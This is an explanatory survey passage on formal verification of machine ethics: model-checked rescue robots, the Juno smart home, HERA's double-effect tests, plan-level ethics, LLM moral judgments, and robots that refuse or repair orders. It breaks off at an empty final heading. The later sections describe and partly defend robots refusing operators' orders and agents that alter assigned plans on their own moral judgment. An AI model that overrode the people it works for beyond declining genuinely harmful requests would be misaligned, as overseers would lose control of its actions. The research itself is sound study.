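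### Why one person still falls in

Dennis and colleagues also checked the robot in a simulated world. They used a 5-by-5 grid because the model checker needs a finite number of states. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving toward the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but it could not prove that the humans always stay out of the hole. The team then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM calculated that human 1 never falls and that human 2 falls with probability 0.71875, or 23/32.

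At the start, the filter detects no threat to the humans, because the robot can't tell that they are in danger until they move. The robot therefore moves to the safe square closest to its goal, which is in a far corner. That move leaves the hole between the robot and human 2 in the runs where human 2 later needs help, so the robot would fall in on its way. If it had chosen at random between equally good squares, the probabilities would have been different.

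The model checker also proved a property that holds for both humans. As Dennis later summarised it, if the robot can always find a safe path to a human when it believes that human is in danger, the human doesn't fall in. This is consistent with PRISM's figure because human 2 falls only in runs where the robot has no safe path. In those runs, human 2 falls whatever the robot does, so any action it picks is still the least bad for the humans. The proofs cover the robot's choice among predicted outcomes but don't guarantee that any of those outcomes is a rescue.

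We can also learn little about real robots from the probabilities. Winfield's e-puck needed time to reach anyone in danger, but the simulated robot can cross the grid in one step. The proofs apply only to the new version of the program. The physical robot used a different one, which chose actions by a weighted sum of scores.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move, such as the move to the corner, will leave the robot with only bad options. It also ignores context and treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. People have to set its priorities because it cannot derive them from first principles. The order of precedence is also strict, so if coming "too close" to a human counts as a harm, the robot must accept its own destruction to avoid it.

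### Verifying a walking robot

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote the ethical part of the robot's controller as a BDI program in Python, the language of the rest of the controller. They also built software that translates this program for the model checker, so nobody has to rewrite it by hand. This brought the proof closer to the program that controls the robot, although the model checker still examines a translation.

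They used two NAO humanoids, one of which played the human, and two objects, one dangerous and one safe. The robot's ordinary controller suggests walking to either object. If neither choice would keep the human safe, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. The program then compares the options in pairs, following Asimov's laws:

1. It prefers the option that keeps the human farther from danger.
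2. If these are equally good and the human has given an order, it prefers the option that brings the robot closer to the place the human named.
3. If these are also equally good, it prefers the option that keeps the robot farther from danger.

Distances beyond a set threshold all count as equally safe. The second comparison fixes a weakness in Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier layer, whose score did not reward obedience.

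The robot obeyed the laws in all five demonstrations. In one, it misjudged walking times and met the human from the side instead of on the path, but the human still stopped. The team then added a rule that favoured interception points where the robot would have longer to wait. With this rule, the robot met the human on the path, but closer to the danger.

With two options to compare, each proof took under a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three options, there were so many combinations that the team stopped the model checker after a week. It was also checking impossible cases, such as one where option 1 is safer than option 2, option 2 is safer than option 3, and option 3 is safer than option 1. No option is best in that case, so the program would choose none. After the team excluded these cases, the proofs took about three days each and covered 1.7 million states.

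Excluding these circular orderings is reasonable because real distances cannot produce them. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs of this in supplementary material, assuming that no two options have exactly the same distance or time. They consider three options enough because the planner adds three, but the robot in the demonstrations compared five because it also considered the two original objects. An error that appears only with four or five options seems unlikely, as the program compares options in pairs, but the model checker did not rule it out.

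The time these proofs take matters because a household robot would have far more than five options. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, also tested whether the computation is feasible. They automatically build a simplified model of an autonomous system from its obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then query it in temporal logic, which can express that something always or eventually happens.

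Bremner and colleagues' proofs do not depend on the value of the safety threshold. The team lowered it from 1.5 metres to 1 metre for the last demonstration, and the robot would satisfy the same properties with a threshold of 10 centimetres. The researchers accept that nobody can prove that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, and aim instead to prove that it acts for the right reasons.

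### Whole plans and changing contexts

Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended ethical principles from single actions to whole plans and studied how hard the resulting judgments are to compute. A robot that judged plans this way could reject the move to the corner because of what might follow, if its model included the humans' possible moves.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes Juno, a system that changes an agent's values to fit the context. Juno attaches a condition, such as "it is night", to a set of changes in those values. When the condition becomes true, Juno applies the changes before it evaluates any action.

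Their example is a smart home that decides whether to switch off a light that is on. Having the light off is worth 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. The home switches the light off if the total is above zero:

| Context | Effect on visibility | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | None | 1 | Switch off |
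| Evening | Poor | 1 − 10 = −9 | Leave on |
| Night | Poor, but nobody minds | 1 + 0 = 1 | Switch off |

If poor visibility had only a single value, the home would either leave people in the dark in the evening or keep the light on all night.

Several contexts can apply at once, so Juno requires that they never give different values to the same thing. This prevents contradictions but does not make the values sensible. In another of the paper's examples, keeping the residents safe is worth 50 and waking them at night is worth −1. Suppose a light sleeper changes the −1 to −60. If the home simply added up the values, it would let the residents sleep through a fire, because 50 − 60 = −10. The consistency rule would not catch this because no other context contradicts the new value. Model checking could, by testing whether the home evacuates the residents in every context. This is useful because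 users may write new contexts while the system is running.

### Which properties to prove

Proofs may still be needed even if the people affected approve the values in advance. Dennis and Fisher (2024) illustrate this in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* with a fault they found in a Juno smart home. A fire breaks out in the dark, and the residents can leave only if the home turns on the lights. The developers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and gave the residents' safety a value of 10. Evacuating the residents therefore has a total value of 9, but the home did not evacuate them.

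The home applied the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. Having the lights on had a negative value, so it counted as a bad effect, and the residents needed the lights to escape. Each value looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have missed the problem. The developers could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, so that the bad effect is no longer a means of escape.

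The home followed its ethical theory, so a proof that it did would not have revealed this fault. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend proving two kinds of property. The first is that the program implements its theory correctly, for instance by always choosing the least bad option. The second is that the theory and its values give the right answer in a particular scenario, for instance that the home always evacuates in a fire, by day or night.

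They applied the second kind to the aircraft's emergency landing. They added an empty field, where landing would violate nothing, and let the model checker vary which sites were available. It confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. A similar check on the runway scenario would have exposed the reversed ranks, because the aircraft would have headed for the other aircraft when it could have turned left.

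These checks require an agreed right answer, which many moral dilemmas lack. Somebody also has to think of each scenario, as with ordinary testing. The model checker can try every variation within a scenario, but it would not have checked the smart home in a fire unless somebody had thought of fires.

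## HERA and double effect: harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The smart home that would not evacuate was applying the *principle of double effect*, which philosophers usually illustrate with two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, which resembles the dilemma in the mine, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley, which kills him.

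Throwing the switch and pushing the man off the bridge both leave one person dead and five alive, so a checker that tests only the resulting state cannot distinguish them. Many people accept the first action but object to the second. One explanation is that the man's death is a *means*, an effect that helps cause the goal, while the death on the side track is a *side effect*, which the bystander foresees but does not need. The five would still live if the person on the side track jumped clear, but they would die if the man on the bridge stepped aside.

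People draw this distinction outside the two classic cases too. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn causal graphs into 50 scenarios with 400 test items. People, GPT-4 and Claude-2 judged some of the items. Both the people and the models rated a harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a necessary means. Whether the agent caused the harm by acting or by failing to act had no clear effect.

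### Removing the harm from the model

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned the distinction into a test that a computer can run. Their software library, HERA (short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents), represents a decision as a *causal agency model*. The model lists the available actions and their possible consequences, and an equation for each consequence gives its causes. The model also assigns each action and consequence a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it is, and lists what the agent intends by each action. No consequence may cause itself, even indirectly, so the computer can work out all the consequences once it knows the action.

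The switch case needs two equations:

- one dies = switch thrown
- five die = switch not thrown

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, later added the footbridge case. In HERA's notation it becomes:

- man dies = man pushed
- five die = man does not die

Each person counts as +1 if alive and −1 if dead. In both cases, acting is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and doing nothing is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

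HERA identifies causes with a *but-for test*. In a model M, an event y is a cause of z (written y ⇝ z) if:

y and z are both true in M, and z is false in M when y is set to false

Setting y to false overrides y's equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. If we set "one dies" to false in the switch case, the switch is still thrown and the five still live, so the death is a side effect. If we set "man dies" to false in the footbridge case, "five die" becomes true, so the man's death is a cause of their survival and therefore a means.

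### The five conditions

Double effect permits an action a if it meets five conditions. In the table, u is utility, I(c) means that the agent intends c, and c₁ to cₙ are the consequences that the action causes by the but-for test:

| Condition | Formula | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is not bad in itself | u(a) ≥ 0 | Met (0) | Not met (−1) |
| The agent intends nothing bad | If I(c), then u(c) ≥ 0 | Met | Met |
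| The agent intends something good | I(c) and u(c) > 0 for some c | Met (5) | Met (5) |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | Never c ⇝ d with u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0 | Met | Not met |
| The good outweighs the bad | u(c₁) + … + u(cₙ) > 0 | Met (4) | Met (4) |

The −1 for pushing comes from the 2019 model, which treats pushing someone off a bridge as bad regardless of the consequences. Without the −1, the action would still fail because the death is a means.

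A utilitarian rule, which permits only the option with the highest total, requires the bystander to throw the switch and to push the man. A do-no-harm rule forbids both because each action causes a death. Only double effect gives different answers in the two cases. (Arkin's governor weighed civilian deaths against the military aim, which resembles the last condition, but it did not test whether the deaths were a means.)

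Double effect permits throwing the switch but does not require it. In these models, doing nothing has no direct consequences for HERA to test, so a robot that followed only this principle could let the five die.

Lindner and colleagues also modelled a problem that a household robot might face. A care robot wants the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise, so it falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief counts as −1 and his health as +5. The belief motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy. If the model is changed so that he doesn't hold the belief, he no longer exercises or becomes healthy, so the belief is a means to his health. Double effect therefore forbids the lie, although the utilitarian rule permits it.

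When principles disagree like this, the robot could hesitate or ask a person. The HERA team built a robot called IMMANUEL that uses stored phrases and movements to discuss such dilemmas and give reasons for its verdicts. Their experiments suggested that it helped some people reflect on their own moral views. Checking the robot's own next movement is a different use, and for that HERA would also need a model of the robot's situation.

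### Harm that would have happened anyway

The but-for test can miss a cause. In another of HERA's dilemmas, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea. Double effect permits this because that person would have drowned anyway, so throwing them overboard is not a but-for cause of their death.

That verdict may be acceptable for the boat, but the same reasoning applies to murder. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the example of someone who shoots a man already dying of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of the man's death, because he would have died without it.

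The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles more of these cases. It lets us hold some other facts fixed while we remove the suspected cause. If we hold fixed the fact that the boat stayed afloat and imagine that nobody threw the man overboard, he lives, so throwing him overboard counts as a cause of his death. A do-no-harm rule that used this definition would forbid it. Double effect would still permit it, because the lighter boat saves the others whether or not the man dies in the water.

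### Using someone merely as a means

The principle of double effect is too strict in some cases. For example, it forbids amputating a leg to save a patient's life, because the amputation is a harm used as a means to a good end. HERA's original models cannot distinguish this case from sacrificing one person to save another, because they do not represent whom a consequence affects.

Lindner and Bentzen added this information to program Kant's rule that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. In their version, an action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them. It treats someone as a means if something that affects them, for better or worse, helps cause a goal. The rule permits an action if everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end. The amputation is permitted because its goal benefits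 the patient, but the footbridge action is not, because the man gains nothing from its goal.

The rule can also forbid actions that harm nobody. Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Both women benefit, but the action is impermissible because Bob uses Alice as a means and her happiness isn't one of his goals. It becomes permissible if he adds her happiness to his goals, even if he does exactly the same thing. A programmer could get a robot's action approved just as easily by adding a goal to its list.

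Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader reading, which counts everyone directly affected as a means. It would forbid throwing the switch, since no goal of that action benefits the person on the side track. Neither reading requires the robot to rescue a drowning person, because walking past does not use that person as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a rule that the robot should choose, among the permitted actions, the one whose goals benefit the most people. They could not find a satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents, though this matters little for a robot.

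### Judging a finished plan

A robot usually needs several actions to reach a goal, and judging each one separately can give the wrong answer. For example, a utilitarian robot could never accept a temporary loss for a larger gain later. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) therefore define each principle for a whole plan. Their models also include events that happen by themselves at set times, such as the trolley's movement along the track.

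| Principle | A plan passes if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not avoid any harm in the final state | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm in the final state is a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It passes the deontological and instrumental-harm tests, its goals include something good and nothing bad, and the final state has a positive total | co-NP-complete |
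| Utilitarian | No reachable state has a higher total than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | No other plan could avoid any harm in its final state | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological test is easy because the computer only has to look up each action in the plan once. For the do-no-harm test, it may have to check what would happen without each possible combination of actions. A plan with 10 actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but one with 30 has more than a billion.

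Testing one action at a time would miss harms that have two sources. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a plan that lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that somebody can see an object. If the program removes the light from one source, the other still lights the room. The program can identify the light as a means only by removing both. Removing every instance of an effect doesn't always work either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while removing one changes it.

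Co-NP-complete means that no known method avoids this kind of explosion in the worst case, although a single harmful combination is easy to confirm once found. The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are probably harder still, because they compare the plan with everything else the robot could have done. Checking a plan can therefore be as difficult as making one.

In both trolley cases, no plan passes the Asimovian test, because whatever the bystander does, somebody dies whom another choice would have saved. A robot that used this test as a veto would have no permitted option, including inaction. Dennis and Fisher's aircraft avoids this problem because it ranks violations and takes the least bad plan.

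These tests also count only harm that is present in the final state. A robot could therefore knock a person over, help them up again and still pass the do-no-harm test. The modeller can prevent this by adding a fact, such as "someone has been hurt", that stays true once it becomes true.

Later work used the same definitions to explain verdicts. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes software that identifies the facts responsible for a plan's failure. In a case based on the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot lies, and the single fact that lying is bad in itself is enough to explain the verdict. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses such explanations to help people work out which principle a robot follows. These explanations also identify something the planner can change.

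### When the check comes too late

Even a good explanation is of little use if the robot has already started a plan it can't repair. In *The Goal after Tomorrow* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research), Pardo and Straßer (2024) show how an agent that follows its norms at every step can still start such a plan.

Their agent wants to meet a friend at a party, and anyone who goes to a party ought to bring snacks. The shops will have closed by the time it arrives. At home, its only goal is to meet the friend, because the duty to bring snacks applies only to people at the party, so its planner proposes going straight there. When it arrives, it gains the goal of having snacks but can't find a plan to get them, although this violation was foreseeable before it left home.

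The belief-desire-intention programs described earlier can make this mistake, and so can agents that revise their goals after every action. Pardo and Straßer propose simulating the plan first and working out which new duties it would create. In the simulation, the agent arrives at the party without snacks and the planner finds no way to fix this from there, so the agent looks for another plan and buys the snacks on the way.

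A post-selection check that simulated the whole plan would also detect the problem, but it could only reject the plan, so the planner has to add the trip to the shop. This is a strong argument for using norms during planning as well as afterwards, provided the robot can predict what it will find. Simulating the plan won't help if the robot doesn't know when the shops close.

Pardo and Straßer acknowledge that it may be possible to translate the norms into a goal for an ordinary planner, such as "meet the friend and have snacks if at the party". The advantage of their own method is that people can write the norm once and let the software work out when it applies. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at Freiburg, also moved the do-no-harm test into planning, with several methods for generating plans that pass it.

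### Adding beliefs and intentions

HERA stores intentions as a list. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) instead uses a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends, so the agent's intentions can follow from its other attitudes. For example, the software derives that the agent intends to save the people on the main track if the agent knows it is in the trolley situation, has a duty in that situation to save them, and believes it has that duty.

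They also require the benefit to exceed a threshold γ, not merely zero. For an action at time t and a horizon H, the condition is:

Σ (y = t+1 to H) [Σ μ(f, y) for each f the action starts − Σ μ(f, y) for each f the action ends] > γ

Here f is a condition of the world, such as a person being dead, and μ is its utility at time y. A longer horizon makes the test stricter because the test then includes later effects.

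Their test for a means removes more than HERA's does. It deletes every statement about the people and things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. The switch still saves the others without the person on the side track, but nothing stops the trolley without the man on the bridge, so only the harm to the man on the bridge is a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated both cases with two people on the main track, a utility of −1 for each death and a threshold of 0.5. The software approved the switch and rejected the push, which failed only because the death was a means. The run times in seconds were:

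| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating no action | 0.591 | 0.602 |
| Simulating the action | 1.116 | 0.801 |
| Testing whether the harm is a means | 0.49 | 0.055 |

Checking prohibitions and intentions took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. This is fast enough for a robot that has a few seconds to decide, but not for one that has to catch someone before they fall. The times come from two small models written by hand. The logic is so expressive that no method can guarantee an answer in every case, which is also true of DIARC's test for forbidden states.

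The informal version of their principle also requires that the agent would prefer not to be in the situation at all. They left this condition out of the software because it involves difficult reasoning about what the agent would have wanted in other circumstances.

### Where the intentions come from

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest adding their check to systems of any design, including neural networks, as long as the check has access to the system's intentions and prohibitions. They use an example of two driverless cars to explain why the check needs intentions as well as actions and utilities. Each car has to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One does so to spare the person, while the other has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Double effect permits only the first car's action. The check could use a car's own report of its intentions,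 but it would then depend on that report being truthful.

An agent's intentions can sometimes be worked out from its choices and beliefs. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that alternative just as good for the agent. We can try this with the trolley utilities:

- **Switch, five survive:** if they were certain to survive anyway, doing nothing would be worth 1 + 5 = 6, which is better than the 4 for acting. The bystander intended their survival.
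- **Switch, one dies:** if that person were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −1 − 5 = −6. The bystander did not intend the death.
- **Footbridge, man dies on the track:** if he were certain to be lying dead on the track anyway, he would stop the trolley, and doing nothing would be worth −1 + 5 = 4. This equals the value of pushing him, so the agent intended his death.

The definition distinguishes means from side effects without a list of intentions. However, applying it requires the agent's own utilities and causal beliefs, which are hard to obtain from a neural network.

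*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) considers agents that act under uncertainty and may be too complex to verify. It measures how much an agent's choices can change the probability of an outcome. A change of 1 means that the agent can ensure or prevent the outcome, and a change near 0 means that its choices hardly matter. This helps identify accidents, since an agent with no influence over a harm can hardly have caused it on purpose. The measure does not separate means from side effects, because the bystander at the switch has complete control over the death on the side track, which is a side effect.

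### Who writes the causal model?

Someone also has to decide which events the model contains, and small differences can reverse the verdict. The footbridge model treats the man's fall onto the track and his death as one event. We could separate them:

- man on track = man pushed
- man dies = man on track
- five die = man not on track

If we set "man dies" to false, the man is still on the track and the five still live. His death is then a side effect, so the principle of double effect permits the push unless the modeller has marked pushing as bad in itself. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

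Dennis and Fisher favour the same kind of change for the smart home, which runs Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. Separating the events gives a sensible answer in the fire case but a bad one in the footbridge case. HERA has no general rule for how finely to divide events, so modellers may choose whichever division gives the verdict they already believe is right.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test is less sensitive to this choice because it removes the man altogether. But it has the opposite fault when the harm and the benefit involve the same person. Removing a patient from the model of a vaccination would remove both the pain of the injection and the patient's immunity, so the test would wrongly count the pain as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when the two effects share an object.

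One reply is that a written model at least makes such choices visible. *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (2025) represents consequentialist and double-effect theories as using the same decision rule with different inputs. This helps people see where they disagree, but someone still has to supply the inputs.

HERA can learn one kind of input, the utilities. Lindner and colleagues showed this with a deliberately silly problem in which a robot doesn't know whether people would rather have a cake or be killed. The robot starts with four models, one for each combination of cakes and deaths being good or bad, and gives each model a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people praise good things with probability 0.8 and bad things with probability 0.2, and that these probabilities are reversed for disapproval.

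After the robot sees someone praise a cake, the probability it gives to each of the two models in which cakes are good rises to 40%. Its confidence that utilitarianism permits baking the cake stays at 50%, because killing might be better than baking. That confidence rises to 80% once the robot sees someone disapprove of a death. The robot learns values this way, but not what causes what, and it will learn the wrong values if people praise the wrong things.

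### Models extracted by language models

Language models may reduce the work of writing causal models by hand. In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) have a language model read a story, list its events in order, and label which ones violated a norm, were intentional, or were causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition. A fixed algorithm then combines these answers into a final judgment. On a benchmark of 1,093 stories and questions, this method consistently brought the language models' judgments closer to people's.

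In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine, though it is her job to do so. Kate notices and knows how to oil it but leaves it alone, and the machine breaks down. The algorithm counts Kate's inaction as a cause because it was intentional and the machine would not have broken down without it. This is close to what HERA needs, but the stories describe past events in clear sentences. A robot would have to extract the same information from its cameras before anything had happened. The benchmark also scores answers by how well they agree with people's judgments about causes, which already depend partly on whom people blame.

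A formal solver can check only whether what a language model extracts is consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B finds moral dilemmas in a text and translates each pair of competing duties into logical constraints for the solver Z3. The model is instructed to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible. Z3 can confirm that the duties conflict, but the conflict may come from the instructions rather than the text.

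Asking a language model for the verdict directly would make the causal model unnecessary. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models all judged it permissible to divert the trolley in the switch case and described their reasoning as utilitarian. Double effect also permits this, so the case can't show which principle a model would follow elsewhere.

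*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, rejected pushing the man in the footbridge case 97% to 100% of the time under four different wordings. OpenAI's older reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, endorsed the push 43% to 71% of the time under one wording. Reversing the order of the answer options cut the share of o3's responses that gave no verdict from 55% to 28%, and most of its responses then rejected the push. HERA's formulas give the same verdict whatever the order of the options. But if a language model writes the causal model, a change in wording could change the equations and therefore the verdict.

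*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) keeps a person in the process for this reason. The user describes a planning problem and chooses principles such as privacy or beneficence. A language model then drafts ethical rules and explains them. The user corrects the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5, and the language model turns them into code for a standard planner. The user then sees the resulting plan beside the one the planner would have made without the rules.

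In an earlier test of the method, the language model successfully generated code 82.2% of the time. The user has to be able to read that code, and most people who would live with a household robot can't. The planner also treats the rules as penalties to add up, so a large enough benefit can still outweigh a harm that double effect would forbid because it is used as a means.

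## Refusing and repairing orders: robots that disobey on moral grounds

The action a robot checks often comes from a person's order instead of its own planner, in which case the check also determines whether the robot obeys. If the robot refuses, the person will want to know why and may argue. Sometimes the person would withdraw the order if they had the same information as the robot.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, gave robots that run on DIARC a way to refuse an order and explain the refusal. DIARC could already test actions and states, but this check comes earlier, when the robot decides whether to adopt the order as a goal. They list five conditions for accepting an order:

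1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do it.
2. **Capacity:** the robot is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing:** the robot can do it now.
4. **Social role:** the robot's role obliges it to do this for this person.
5. **Permissibility:** doing it violates no norm.

Few people would object to a robot refusing for any of the first three reasons. The other two need more defence, and *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, gives examples of what goes wrong without them. A robot with no notion of roles would follow any stranger in the street who asked it to. If a builder asked for one more plank, a robot that doesn't understand property might tear one off the neighbour's fence.

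In the 2015 system, a supervisor's order creates an obligation unless it concerns something reserved for administrators. The robot then applies this rule, where O means obligatory and P permitted:

O(a) and not P(not a) → adopt a as a goal

In ordinary deontic logic the second condition is redundant, because it is equivalent to O(a). It matters here because the obligation comes from who gave the order, while the permission to omit the action comes from a safety rule. If a supervisor orders something unsafe, the robot derives both O(a) and P(not a), which contradict each other, and the rule gives priority to safety.

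### A robot at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, the same type of small humanoid that Vanderelst and Winfield used. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. The operator then told it to walk forward while it was standing at the edge of a table. It answered that it couldn't because there was no support ahead. When the operator repeated the order, the robot objected that this was unsafe. The operator promised to catch it. The robot said okay and walked forward when ordered again.

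The two refusals came from different parts of the software. At the first order, the robot had no information about danger, so it accepted the goal and started its walking script. The script switched on the sonar, found no surface ahead and failed, and the software stored this fact. At the second order, the robot could use the stored fact to infer that walking a metre might harm it, so it rejected the order without starting the script. The promise then created an exception to the rule that walking off an edge causes harm.

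The permissibility test therefore worked only because someone had written a sonar check into the walking script. The robot also took the operator's word that they would catch it. None of the published rules checks whether the operator is close enough to do so, or intends to. That is tolerable when only the robot can get hurt, but a robot that gave up its objection this easily would be dangerous if the order put someone else at risk.

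Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid followed Asimov's laws, so it walked into danger when a person ordered it to. But the robot on the table may refuse orders that would harm it, because its safety rule covers harm to any agent, including itself. Briggs and colleagues defend this with the example of a robot ordered off a cliff. If the order was a mistake, refusing alerts the person to it, and if the order was malicious, refusing protects the robot's owner.

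The demonstrations were a proof of concept, and Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations for each type of failure by hand. The software first checks whether the robot knows how to do what it was told, and it stops at the first failed check. A robot with no script for stealing would therefore answer an order to steal a wallet by saying that it doesn't know how. This answer is true, but it suggests that the robot would steal the wallet if somebody taught it how.

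### Getting the reason from the planner

A robot can also accept an order whose first step is harmless and discover only later that the next step breaks a norm. Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, addressed this by connecting DIARC to a planner that treats norms as constraints on the whole plan. A norm that forbids x in context C becomes:

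for every step k: not (C holds at k and x holds at k)

The planner combines the goal, the available actions and the norms into one logical formula, and a solver searches for a plan that satisfies it. If no plan does, the solver returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a minimal set of goals, norms and action requirements that cannot all hold at once. The core can serve as the reason for refusing.

The team tested this with a wheeled robot ordered to report who was in a room. It had to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. One norm forbade taking pictures in a washroom. The planner returned the three-step plan for the corridor, the laboratory and the study room. For the washroom, it returned a core showing that taking a picture is incompatible with being there.

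If the robot had checked only its next action, it would have gone ahead with the noise, which no norm forbids. It would then have startled everybody in the washroom before finding out that it couldn't continue.

Jackson and colleagues gave the software recorded laser scans so that it could recognise each room, and the robot did not carry out the plans. They left turning a core into a spoken refusal for later work. A core may also not fully explain a refusal. If an order breaks two unrelated norms, a minimal core need contain only one of them, so a person who rewords the order to avoid that problem may get a second refusal.

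### Five agents that share a planner

Refusing outright is a poor response when the order is good and only part of the plan is objectionable. For example, a rescue robot should not abandon a victim because the shortest route crosses a fire. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) therefore studies agents that change their plan while carrying it out.

In the simulation, a rescue vehicle moves on a grid and can carry two victims to a safe haven. A user assigns it one victim to rescue, and it may come across others on the way. Each victim has a deadline, after which the vehicle can no longer rescue them. Some cells are hazard zones, and entering one violates a norm.

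All five agents use the same *hierarchical task network* planner, which breaks a task such as "rescue John" into smaller and smaller tasks until it has an ordered list of single actions. The agents differ only in when they alter, or "repair", this list during the mission.

Four of them are what Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call moral rebels, and three of these compare the current state, s, with a projected state, s′, in which the vehicle has reached an extra victim, v, and picked them up. They score each state as follows:

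U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The conditions for altering the list are:

| Agent | Condition for a repair |
|---|---|
| Amoral | None; it never alters the list |
| Utilitarian | U(s′) > U(s) |
| Deontic | Some available action b leads to a state that the norms prefer to the result of the planned action a |
| Combined | Allowed(s, v) and U(s′) > U(s) |
| Dutiful | Allowed(s, v) and CanStillSucceed(s, v) and U(s′) > U(s) |

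"Allowed" means the extra victim is not inside a hazard zone. "CanStillSucceed" means the vehicle can make the detour and still reach the assigned victim before the deadline. The dutiful agent may pick up at most one extra victim per mission.

The deontic agent replaces only the next action and keeps the rest of the list. The agents that pick up extra victims insert a detour and have the planner rebuild the actions that follow it. They consider a detour only if the vehicle has room, its next action is a move and the victim is within five cells.

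In this test, the utilitarian agent differs from the combined agent in its route, because it will drive through a hazard, unlike the combined agent. "Allowed" does not distinguish the two, since the utilitarian agent's full rule also excludes victims inside hazard zones.

### John, Sheila and Max

In the paper's example, the user orders the vehicle to rescue John, and hazards lie on the direct route to him. Sheila and Max also need help.

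| Agent | What it does | Result for John |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Drives straight toward John through the hazards | Depends on the time lost in the hazards |
| Utilitarian | Turns aside through hazards to pick up Sheila | His deadline expires |
| Deontic | Takes a longer route around the hazards | Rescued |
| Combined | Goes around the hazards to pick up Sheila | His deadline expires |
| Dutiful | Declines to fetch Sheila, goes around the hazards to John, then picks up Max | Rescued |

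The utilitarian agent chooses to pick up Sheila without comparing her rescue with John's death. Suppose Sheila is four clear cells away. Having her aboard adds 50 points and the trip subtracts 4, so the score rises by 46 and the agent turns aside to get her. John's death would subtract 100, but the formula doesn't count it because the projection stops once Sheila is in the vehicle, before he dies. If his deadline had expired during those four moves, the agent would have left her and driven on.

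This fault comes more from the short horizon than from utilitarianism. A utilitarian agent that projected the whole mission would predict that saving Sheila leads to John's death and has no overall benefit.

The dutiful agent looks ahead to John's deadline, but it treats the assignment as absolute. If two people were waiting where Sheila is, it would still leave both of them to reach John. Whether a promise to rescue one person should outweigh the lives of two others is a moral question, which the agent's designers settled in advance by joining the conditions with "and".

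### What the simulations found

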